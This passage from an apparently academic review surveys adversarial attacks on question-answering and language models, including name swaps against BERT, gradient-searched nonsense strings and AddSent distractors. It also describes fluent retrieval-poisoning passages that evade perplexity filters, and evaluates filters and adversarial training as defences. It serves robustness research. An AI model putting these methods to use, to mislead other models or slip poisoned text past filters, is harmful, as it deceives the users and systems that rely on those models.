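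A paragraph says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99.

The program replaces names with other names of a similar type, or ordinary words with others of the same part of speech. It looks for an altered question *x*′ to which the model gives the same answer *y* with a higher probability than before:

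P(*y* | *x*′) > P(*y* | *x*)

In its largest search, the name-swapping attack could make up to six swaps and test at most 7,680 versions of a question. It succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Swapping ordinary words succeeded on more than 60% with a very small search and on up to 95% with a larger one.

Some successful attacks don't reveal a mistake by BERT, because the altered question makes no sense or still has the same answer. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful attacks of each kind and found that 84% of the name swaps and 51% of the word swaps were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none. Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives about 46% for names and 48% for words. The two attacks therefore expose similar numbers of real mistakes, although word swaps succeed far more often. The true figures may be higher, since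 one question often had several successful alterations and the check covered only some of them.

These questions are nearly all grammatical, so broken grammar is not what misleads BERT. In the Oppenheimer example, BERT likely connected "renamed" and "Spanish attack" with the only new name in the paragraph and gave little weight to what was renamed in the question. Simple word matching doesn't explain the result, because "Fort Caroline" is in the paragraph and "Robert Oppenheimer" is not. If BERT had been counting shared words, its confidence should have fallen.

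Training data had a large effect. With one swap and a small search, name swaps succeeded on 70% of questions against a model trained on the original SQuAD, but on only 34% against a model trained on SQuAD 2.0. The model mattered too. Against RoBERTa, the largest search succeeded on 34.5% of questions. Welbl and colleagues also trained BERT to mark randomly altered questions as unanswerable. Its F1 score under AddSent rose from 66.0% to 70.3%, although its training included no AddSent sentences. The two weaknesses therefore probably have a common cause. A model that is insensitive to the change from Fort Caroline to Oppenheimer in a question is also likely to be insensitive to the change from ABC to NBC in a distractor.

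### Models that rely too much on grammatical form

Large language models can also give grammar too much weight. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If many geography questions in the training data have this form, a model may learn to treat the form as a sign that a question is about geography.

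To test for this, they compared five versions of a prompt:

- The *exact* version uses the wording of the training data, such as "Where is Paris located?"
- The *synonym* version keeps the template and the meaning: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- The *antonym* version keeps the template but breaks the meaning: "Where is Paris undefined?"
- The *disfluent* version fills the template with random words of the right parts of speech: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
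- The *paraphrase* version keeps the meaning but changes the template: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

"France" is the right answer to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions of the question. One model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", so it may have been responding to the template.

In the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues further trained the open OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France. Every subject area had its own template, with neutral wording. All statements about countries, for example, had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers then asked the models to complete the pairs, either in the usual template or in one that belonged to another subject, such as literary genres. A model that had learned only the facts would do equally well with both. These are the scores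 in percent:

| Model and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, usual | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1 billion parameters, other subject's | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7 billion parameters, usual | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7 billion parameters, other subject's | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13 billion parameters, usual | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
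| 13 billion parameters, other subject's | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

Moving a pair to another subject's template lowered accuracy in the exact version by 41 to 54 points, even though completing the new sentence still required the same fact. Antonyms made almost no difference in the usual template, so the models completed the pair even when the sentence no longer stated a connection. Both results show that language models respond to the form of a sentence.

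But the results in the disfluent column count against the claim that parts of speech alone trigger the answer. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template as the original question, but prompts like it worked only 13% to 24% of the time, about as often as in another subject's template or less often. The example is therefore not typical of this experiment. Prompts still worked when synonyms or antonyms replaced the original words, but usually failed with random words. Since synonyms and antonyms tend to occur in similar contexts, a model may represent them in similar ways. The OLMo models probably learned to link a subject with a family of phrases that are similar in both grammatical form and wording.

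The evidence from models that the researchers did not train themselves is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo 2, Llama 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with instructions for classifying tweets and sentence pairs. They had no record of which templates each model had seen with which texts, so they counted a template as "usual" for a text if the model answered correctly with the template's exact version, and as "foreign" if it did not. GPT-4o then scored 69% on synonym versions of the "usual" templates for tweets and 36% on synonym versions of the "foreign" ones. This method would produce a gap whatever the model had learned about subjects, because an instruction that worked for a particular tweet will probably work again after a few synonym swaps, and one that failed will probably fail again.

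Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on the instructions. They did not test models that reason at length before answering. The controlled experiment shows that a language model can learn such a link, but not how often current systems rely on one.

### Strings that only look like noise

An ungrammatical attack might contain a meaning that a model can recover but people can't. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that seem meaningless to people but from which a model can recover an ordinary sentence. In one example, the original sentence says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. Its "unnatural" version begins "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collected".

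The search resembles the one for triggers but has the opposite aim. It starts with the words of a sentence *S* in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then uses gradients to propose replacements for one token at a time, and keeps the string *x* with the highest value of

Σ log P(*S* | *x*, *t*)

Here P is the probability that a model writes the original sentence given *x* and an instruction *t*, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The sum is over the instructions and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

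Duan and colleagues then replaced the background text of reading questions with these strings and left the questions in plain English. The first set, SynContextQA, has 100 short texts about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. The second, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K. As a baseline, the researchers used the search's starting point, which is the original words in random order with the exclamation marks. The table gives the accuracy of five models that took no part in the search, in percent:

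| Model | SynContextQA: original | Shuffled | Searched | SimGSM8K: original | Shuffled | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The paper's summary reports that models recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on SynContextQA and 61.6% on SimGSM8K. Each figure is a ratio of average accuracies, such as 80 to 98, not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

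Keywords that survive from the original text explain much of this. Shuffled words alone scored an average of 54% on SynContextQA and 27% on SimGSM8K, about two thirds and half of the searched strings' scores, respectively. The questions also help. For example, one text says that EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and one of its questions asks which company launched such an initiative. The question supplies nearly the whole sentence in good English, so the model only has to find a company's name in the string. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of a string moved closer to that of the original sentence as the model processed the question, most sharply at the words related to the text.

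The search still added about 26 points to the shuffled baseline on SynContextQA and 28 on SimGSM8K, so a random arrangement of the surviving words explains only part of the result. Some of the apparent noise has an ordinary meaning. The string for the EcoGardens sentence contains "nouvelles packstoff", which combines a French word for "new" with a German word for packing material. The search can also put related words in a more helpful order, which would matter most in the mathematics problems. For example, to count all the arms, a model must match each number to the right animal and work out 7 × 5 + 14.

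Duan and colleagues tried to rule out keywords as the explanation with another baseline, which keeps only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influence a model. On SimGSM8K, Llama 3 70B scored at most 28% with these texts, compared with 75% on the searched strings. But the comparison is unfair. In the starfish example, even the 70% version had lost the number 14, so no reader could have solved the problem from it. They also ran a better test, which forbade the search from using any of the original tokens. They report that performance was much worse but give no figures. The strings therefore seem to depend on fragments of the original text, which models can pick out and reassemble better than one might expect. The paper has no human scores, so it is unclear how much a patient reader could recover from the strings.

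### Three explanations of AddAny's success

These experiments narrow down what AddAny's results could mean, although nobody has repeated them on the 2017 models with AddAny's own strings.

Word order affects the output of language models. BERT-type models reject shuffled sentences when the task is to judge grammar, and shuffling changed about 30% of RoBERTa's correct labels on MNLI, so the strict claim that models match words and ignore order is false. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that models give a lot of weight to shared words and to the expected type of answer, and often too little to how the words fit together. This explains why the question's words made AddAny so much stronger than AddCommon, and why fluent distractors succeed. It doesn't explain why a large part of AddAny's damage disappeared on other models, since a string full of question words should mislead any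 model that matches words.

Unfamiliar input explains that part better. The Wikipedia paragraphs used in training contain no strings like AddAny's, so a model's responses to such strings depend on accidents of its design and training. AddAny's search finds the accidents that favour a wrong answer, and these differ from model to model. The confident answers to shuffled and reduced text support this explanation, because they show that models' confidence doesn't reliably fall when the input stops looking like English. Unfamiliarity alone is not enough, though. Random common words did almost no damage in the film-plot experiment by Blohm and colleagues. Most nonsense is harmless, but allowing it gives the search many more strings to try.

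Little evidence suggests that AddAny's strings carry a hidden meaning. Duan's search rewarded strings from which a model could reconstruct a particular sentence, whereas AddAny accepted any string that produced a wrong answer. Duan's strings also worked on five models not used in the search, as expected if they carried information that many models can use. If an AddAny string conveyed the false claim that Tesla moved somewhere else, it should have misled Match-LSTM about as effectively as it misled BiDAF. The comparison is imperfect because the 2017 models were tiny and unlike one another, while large language models share much of their design and training data. Still, if only one trained copy of a model can detect a string's supposed meaning, that meaning is hard to distinguish from a quirk of that copy.

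Fluent attacks are therefore better evidence for claims about understanding, even though AddAny lowered the scores further. When BERT answers that Robert Oppenheimer was renamed San Mateo, it is clear what the question means and why the answer is wrong, and many models make the same kind of mistake. BiDAF's answer of "medical" to a question about a city is just as plainly wrong, but it may show more about one copy of BiDAF than about how language models read.

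## Detecting nonsense text and training models to resist it

A developer can protect a model by removing suspicious text before the model reads it, or by adding attack text to the training data so that the model learns to ignore it. Filters work well against most nonsense because it looks so different from ordinary writing, but they do little against fluent attacks. Training can help against both, though models often learn to recognise one particular attack and little else.

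### How a perplexity filter works

Most filters measure perplexity, which can be far higher for nonsense found by search than for ordinary text. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) searched for nonsense prefixes that would make a small language model continue a text as the real opening would. Measured with a separate Llama model, the nonsense had a perplexity of about 17,300, compared with 44 for the real text.

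A filter for strings like AddAny's could work as follows. The numbers are made up for illustration.

1. *Score a window.* Suppose an attacker adds ten nonsense words to a 100-word paragraph. A language model gives the paragraph's words an average −log P of 3 and the nonsense words an average of 9. The average for the whole text is (100 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 110, or about 3.5. That is a perplexity of about 35, not far above the paragraph's original 20. The filter therefore moves a ten-word window along the text and keeps the highest score. The window that covers the nonsense scores 9, a perplexity of about 8,100.
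2. *Set a threshold.* The developer scores 1,000 honest paragraphs in the same way. If ten of them contain a window that scores above 8, a threshold of 8 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.
3. *Flag the text.* The attacked paragraph scores 9, so the filter flags it.
4. *Count the false alarms.* Suppose the filter then checks 10,000 honest paragraphs and 10 attacked ones. It flags about 100 honest paragraphs. Even if it catches every attack, only 10 of its 110 flags, or 9%, are correct.

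A short window makes a short nonsense string easier to detect, but it also gives high scores to harmless text with several rare names in one phrase. The developer then has to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe a filter called RAGuard, which checks the passages that a retriever has found before an LLM reads them. They report that scoring whole passages was ineffective, so RAGuard splits each passage into two parts. If *f* is the average −log P of a part, the filter computes

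difference = *f*(first part) − *f*(second part)

maximum = the larger of *f*(first part) and *f*(second part)

If a passage has nonsense at one end, perplexity differs sharply between its parts. When the whole passage is nonsense, that difference may be small, but the maximum perplexity is higher. Natural-sounding text can pass both tests, so RAGuard also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question.

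Cheng and colleagues take their thresholds from a random sample of texts in the collection and say that one setting limits false alarms to 2.5%. But their three tests together could flag up to 10% of legitimate texts like those in the sample, because the difference test removes 2.5% at each end of the range and each of the other two can remove another 2.5%. The similarity test may flag many more, because a retriever selects passages for their similarity to the question, so even legitimate ones will be much more similar to it than a random text is.

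### Fluent attacks and unusual honest text

Recent tests of perplexity filters mostly use attacks that plant whole passages in a retrieval system's collection. Many of these passages make false claims, so they aren't distractors in the strict sense. But a perplexity filter scores only the wording, so the results apply to fluent distractors too.

*MIRAGE* (2025) compares nonsense and fluent text under the same filter. Passages from GCG, a gradient search similar to the one for triggers, had a median log-perplexity of nearly 5.0. The paper's own fluent passages had a median of about 1.0, the same as honest documents. A perplexity threshold would therefore catch most of the GCG passages, but it would catch almost none of the fluent ones unless it also removed honest documents.

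Other fluent attacks evade perplexity filters even better, because honest text varies so much. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured perplexity on passages for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Honest passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few must have been extremely high. The attack passages had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of only 2.1. A filter that flags high perplexity would therefore flag the most unusual honest passages first.

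The paper summarises this with the *AUC*, the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack passage a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC was 0.548, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect filter would give 1. On a set of financial texts, the attack passages were more fluent than the honest ones, so the usual filter, which flags high perplexity, missed them all. A filter that flagged low perplexity would have removed the clearest honest passages instead.

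The filter had an AUC of 0.23 in *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on fact-checking systems. That is far worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. The test mixed one attack passage with nine honest ones for each claim, and the filter flagged over 60% of the honest passages but under 20% of the attack passages. At that ratio, 1,000 passages would produce more than 540 false alarms and fewer than 20 correct flags.

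An attack can raise a document's perplexity and still leave it within the normal range. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), the edits raised the perplexity of every attacked document, but none reached the highest value among roughly 50,000 ordinary documents, and most stayed below the 100 highest. The paper concludes that perplexity filtering is ineffective, but a filter that removes only 100 ordinary documents is very mild. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would remove about 500 and might catch many more of the attacks.

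People also find fluent attacks hard to spot. For *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language-processing research checked 600 documents. They flagged only 22 of the 150 fluent attack documents (14.7%), along with 11 of the 150 honest ones (7.3%). The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), though the paper warns that this doesn't prove the two kinds are indistinguishable.

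Text can pass a perplexity filter without being good English, like the low-perplexity texts that ended in "to to to to to". A filter catches nonsense only if the attacker didn't search for text with low perplexity.

### What BiDAF learned from AddSent

Jia and Liang tested whether a model could learn to resist their sentences. Running the full AddSent program on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they left out the crowdworkers and generated one raw sentence for each training example. They trained one BiDAF model on the original data plus these examples, and another on the original data alone. These are the F1 scores:

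| Test | Original training | With AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

In the second row, retraining looks like a nearly complete defence. But the modified test changes only two superficial details. It puts the sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end, and it uses new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The model trained on the original data performed equally on both tests, so these changes don't make the distractors inherently more misleading.

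Jia and Liang conclude that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Both rules work perfectly on the added training examples, where the last sentence never contains the correct answer and "Jeff Dean" is always wrong. The model could therefore do well on them without comparing ABC with NBC or detecting that a sentence was about the wrong person.

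### More varied distractors

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both shortcuts. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It takes each fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer, so a name that is wrong in one example may be right in another. They tested it on a stronger version of BiDAF that uses ELMo word vectors, with attack examples making up 20% of the training data. The F1 scores were:

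| Training | No attack | AddSent | AddSent, at the front | AddSent, at the front with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

The middle row helps separate the two shortcuts. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5, so position was the more important cue. A model trained with distractors only at the front had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8% when they were at the front and 60.2% when they were at the end.

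AddSentDiverse removed nearly all of this dependence, but its training and test sentences still came from similar rules. A model could learn to spot a question with a changed name or an antonym without getting better at other kinds of distractor.

Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word, marking whether a synonym or an antonym of that word appeared in the other text. With AddSentDiverse training, these inputs raised F1 under AddSent from 77.0% to 78.9%. The gain without attack examples in training was about the same, from 42.5% to 44.6%, although Wang and Bansal argue that the inputs help only in combination with such examples. The one clear benefit of the combination was that it brought F1 on ordinary questions back to 84.5%, almost the level before retraining. In nearly two thirds of the remaining errors under AddSent, the model had also been wrong on the unaltered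 paragraph.

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report an almost complete defence against AddSent, but their test has the same weakness as the first one. They trained ELECTRA, a BERT-type model with 110 million parameters, on 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples. Its exact-match score under AddSent rose from 68.9% to 88.4%. Adding a training objective that taught the model to score the correct name or date above others of the same type raised the score to 89.9%, compared with 90.7% on ordinary questions.

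Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested the model only on AddSent and ordinary SQuAD, so it may have learned where the distractors appear. The training data also included 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the 3,560 in the public file, which contains several versions of many questions. If they split the file at random, the model saw many of the test questions and their correct answers during training. That could also explain why retraining raised its score on ordinary development questions by 4.5 points, when Jia and Liang saw a slight fall, as did Wang and Bansal.

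The 2026 analysis of AddSent errors needs similar caution. For an ELECTRA model with 14 million parameters, it attributes 40.4% of the errors to negation and 29.9% to confusion between names or other answers of the same type. But AddSent mostly changes names and numbers or uses antonyms, and it isn't designed to insert words like "not", so the negation category may simply count paragraphs that contain a negation. The analysis also classifies only 20.7% of errors as answers taken from a distractor, far below Jia and Liang's 96.6%. Jia and Liang counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack, whereas the 2026 analysis includes every error, even partly correct answers such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". Many of those errors probably have nothing to do with the added sentence.

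### Training models to use word order

AddSentDiverse teaches a model to notice changed words but can't teach it much about word order, because the distractor and the question already contain different words. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018) uses examples with almost the same words in a different order. All of them are sentences, although some are absurd.

One set starts from SNLI hypotheses that follow from their premises, such as "A woman is using a large umbrella". A program makes the sentence passive, "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", and keeps the entailment label. It then swaps the two nouns to get "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which it labels as a contradiction. Another set is made by swapping people's names in factual claims, so that "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" becomes "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's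 name".

The table gives percent accuracy on the swapped sentences before and after training on examples of the same kind. The third model is an early transformer pretrained on large amounts of text.

| Model | Nouns, before | Nouns, after | Names, before | Names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 1.1 | 50.4 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| ESIM | 1.4 | 98.3 | 2.9 | 62.3 |
| Pretrained transformer | 5.4 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 75.4 |

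Before retraining, ESIM, the transformer and Decomposable Attention almost always treated a swapped sentence as if its meaning had not changed. ESIM and the transformer then learned to tell the difference. No amount of training could teach Decomposable Attention to do so, because its design gives the same output for the same words in any order.

The near-perfect scores on swapped nouns overstate what the models learned. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, labelled 96% of these sentences correctly. It could do so by learning which sentences are implausible, such as one in which a woman is used by an umbrella. On swapped names, the same kind of classifier scored only 15.9%, so the models' 62% and 75% there are better evidence that they had learned to compare word order, though those scores come from just 69 test examples.

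### Does training on one kind protect against the other?

Liu and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they trained the same models on distracting sentences and on searched nonsense, and tested both versions on both kinds of text. For the sentences, they used AddSentDiverse. For the nonsense, they developed a method that works in rounds:

1. Insert ten artificial word vectors between two sentences of a training paragraph. Each one is a weighted average of the vectors of up to 200 real words, *e*′ = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1.
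2. Use gradients to adjust the weights until the model places its answer inside the inserted text and gives the correct answer a low probability.
3. Replace each artificial vector with the real word that has the largest weight.
4. Add the altered paragraphs to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat the search against the new version.

For a question about combustion, the search against QANet produced "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best", and QANet answered "burnt". The method pushed the text towards the question's words in some searches and away from them in others. This made the nonsense more varied, and leaving it out lowered the smaller BERT's average score across five attacks from 73.0% to 69.7%.

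The table shows how many F1 points each kind of training added under three attacks. "Extended" is Liu and colleagues' version of AddAny. Its strings also use words from the passage and a wider range of common words.

| Model | Sentences: AddSent | Sentences: AddAny | Sentences: extended | Nonsense: AddSent | Nonsense: AddAny | Nonsense: extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | +25.4 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +1.2 | +12.1 | +3.6 |
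| BERT, smaller | +30.5 | +37.1 | +8.4 | +7.3 | +35.7 | +17.9 |
| BERT, larger | +26.1 | +26.9 | +6.4 | +2.9 | +27.9 | +12.5 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | +24.3 | +21.8 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +23.8 | +10.9 |

Training the three pretrained models on AddSentDiverse sentences protected them against AddAny about as well as training on nonsense did, but training on nonsense gave much less protection against AddSent. A model can learn to reject nonsense because it looks strange, which doesn't help against a distractor in good English. To reject an AddSentDiverse sentence, the model has to compare it with the question, and that comparison can also help it reject a string of question words.

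This protection seems to depend on the words in the attack. Training on sentences helped much less against the extended strings than against ordinary AddAny strings, probably because the extended strings contain fewer of the question's words. It gave QANet no protection against nonsense. QANet lacks the language pretraining of the other three models, which may have allowed them to generalize from sentences to nonsense.

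These results are limited because the AddAny strings were ready-made, and Liu and colleagues do not report a new search against the retrained models. A new search might undo much of the gain, as one largely did for the reward model that Tamber and colleagues had trained on gradient-guided swaps.

For in-place edits, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, also found that unnatural training examples gave limited protection against more natural attacks. Their unnatural examples came from DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, as in "pKorly executed comedy". The more natural ones came from TextFooler, which might write "faintly executed comedy" instead. They retrained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each kind and then attacked it with TextFooler and with PWWS, another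 attack that uses synonyms. These are the accuracies under attack, in percent:

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Misspellings | TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
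| News articles | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler examples did, and using four times as many misspellings did not close the gap. DistilBERT's internal vectors for the misspelled texts were closer together than those for TextFooler's texts, so the misspellings probably prepared the model for a narrower range of inputs. Each misspelled text took 0.15 seconds to produce, compared with 0.7 for TextFooler's, but that is a small time saving for much weaker protection.

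Unrealistic examples don't always fail. In the same study, they completely protected a botnet traffic detector. The text results concern misspelled sentences, which still have a meaning, and the study did not test whether TextFooler examples protect against misspellings.

Gabrielli and colleagues tried to make a model resist nonsense without showing it any. A language model normally learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Their method, *inverse language modelling*, also trains the model to recover the input words from the gradients. The total loss is

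loss = loss for predicting the next words + 2 × loss for recovering the input

The idea is that a model whose output depends more closely on its input should be harder to steer with an unrelated string. The success rate of nonsense strings found by search fell from 95.9% to 82.8% in the version of the model that recovered text best. It fell to 0.8% in another version, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result, but Gabrielli and colleagues could not explain it. The search relies on gradients, which this training changes, so the training may have made effective strings harder to find without making the model harder to fool. Testing the model with strings found on another model, or with a search that doesn't use gradients, would help show whether this happened.

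The model in these experiments had only three layers and was trained on simple children's stories. The experiments did not include a fluent attack, so the results don't measure protection from misleading sentences.

### Which kind of text matters more in practice

Fluent text is probably the greater problem for systems that read outside documents, such as search engines and retrieval-based assistants. An attacker who uses nonsense has to search for a sequence that works, and a filter that needs little compute may then remove it. A fluent passage can pass the same filter, and it often works on a model that the attacker has never queried. Training against fluent attacks also gives some protection against nonsense, at least in pretrained models, while training against nonsense gives only weak protection against fluent attacks.

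Nonsense matters more where an attacker can make many queries and nobody filters or reads the text, and reward models are the clearest case. A perplexity filter might catch some of the gibberish that earns high rewards, but the successful responses contained many repeated strings, which are easy to predict and so can pass the filter. Filtering is also harder in collections full of code, tables or lists of names, where a threshold low enough to catch nonsense could remove a good deal of legitimate text.
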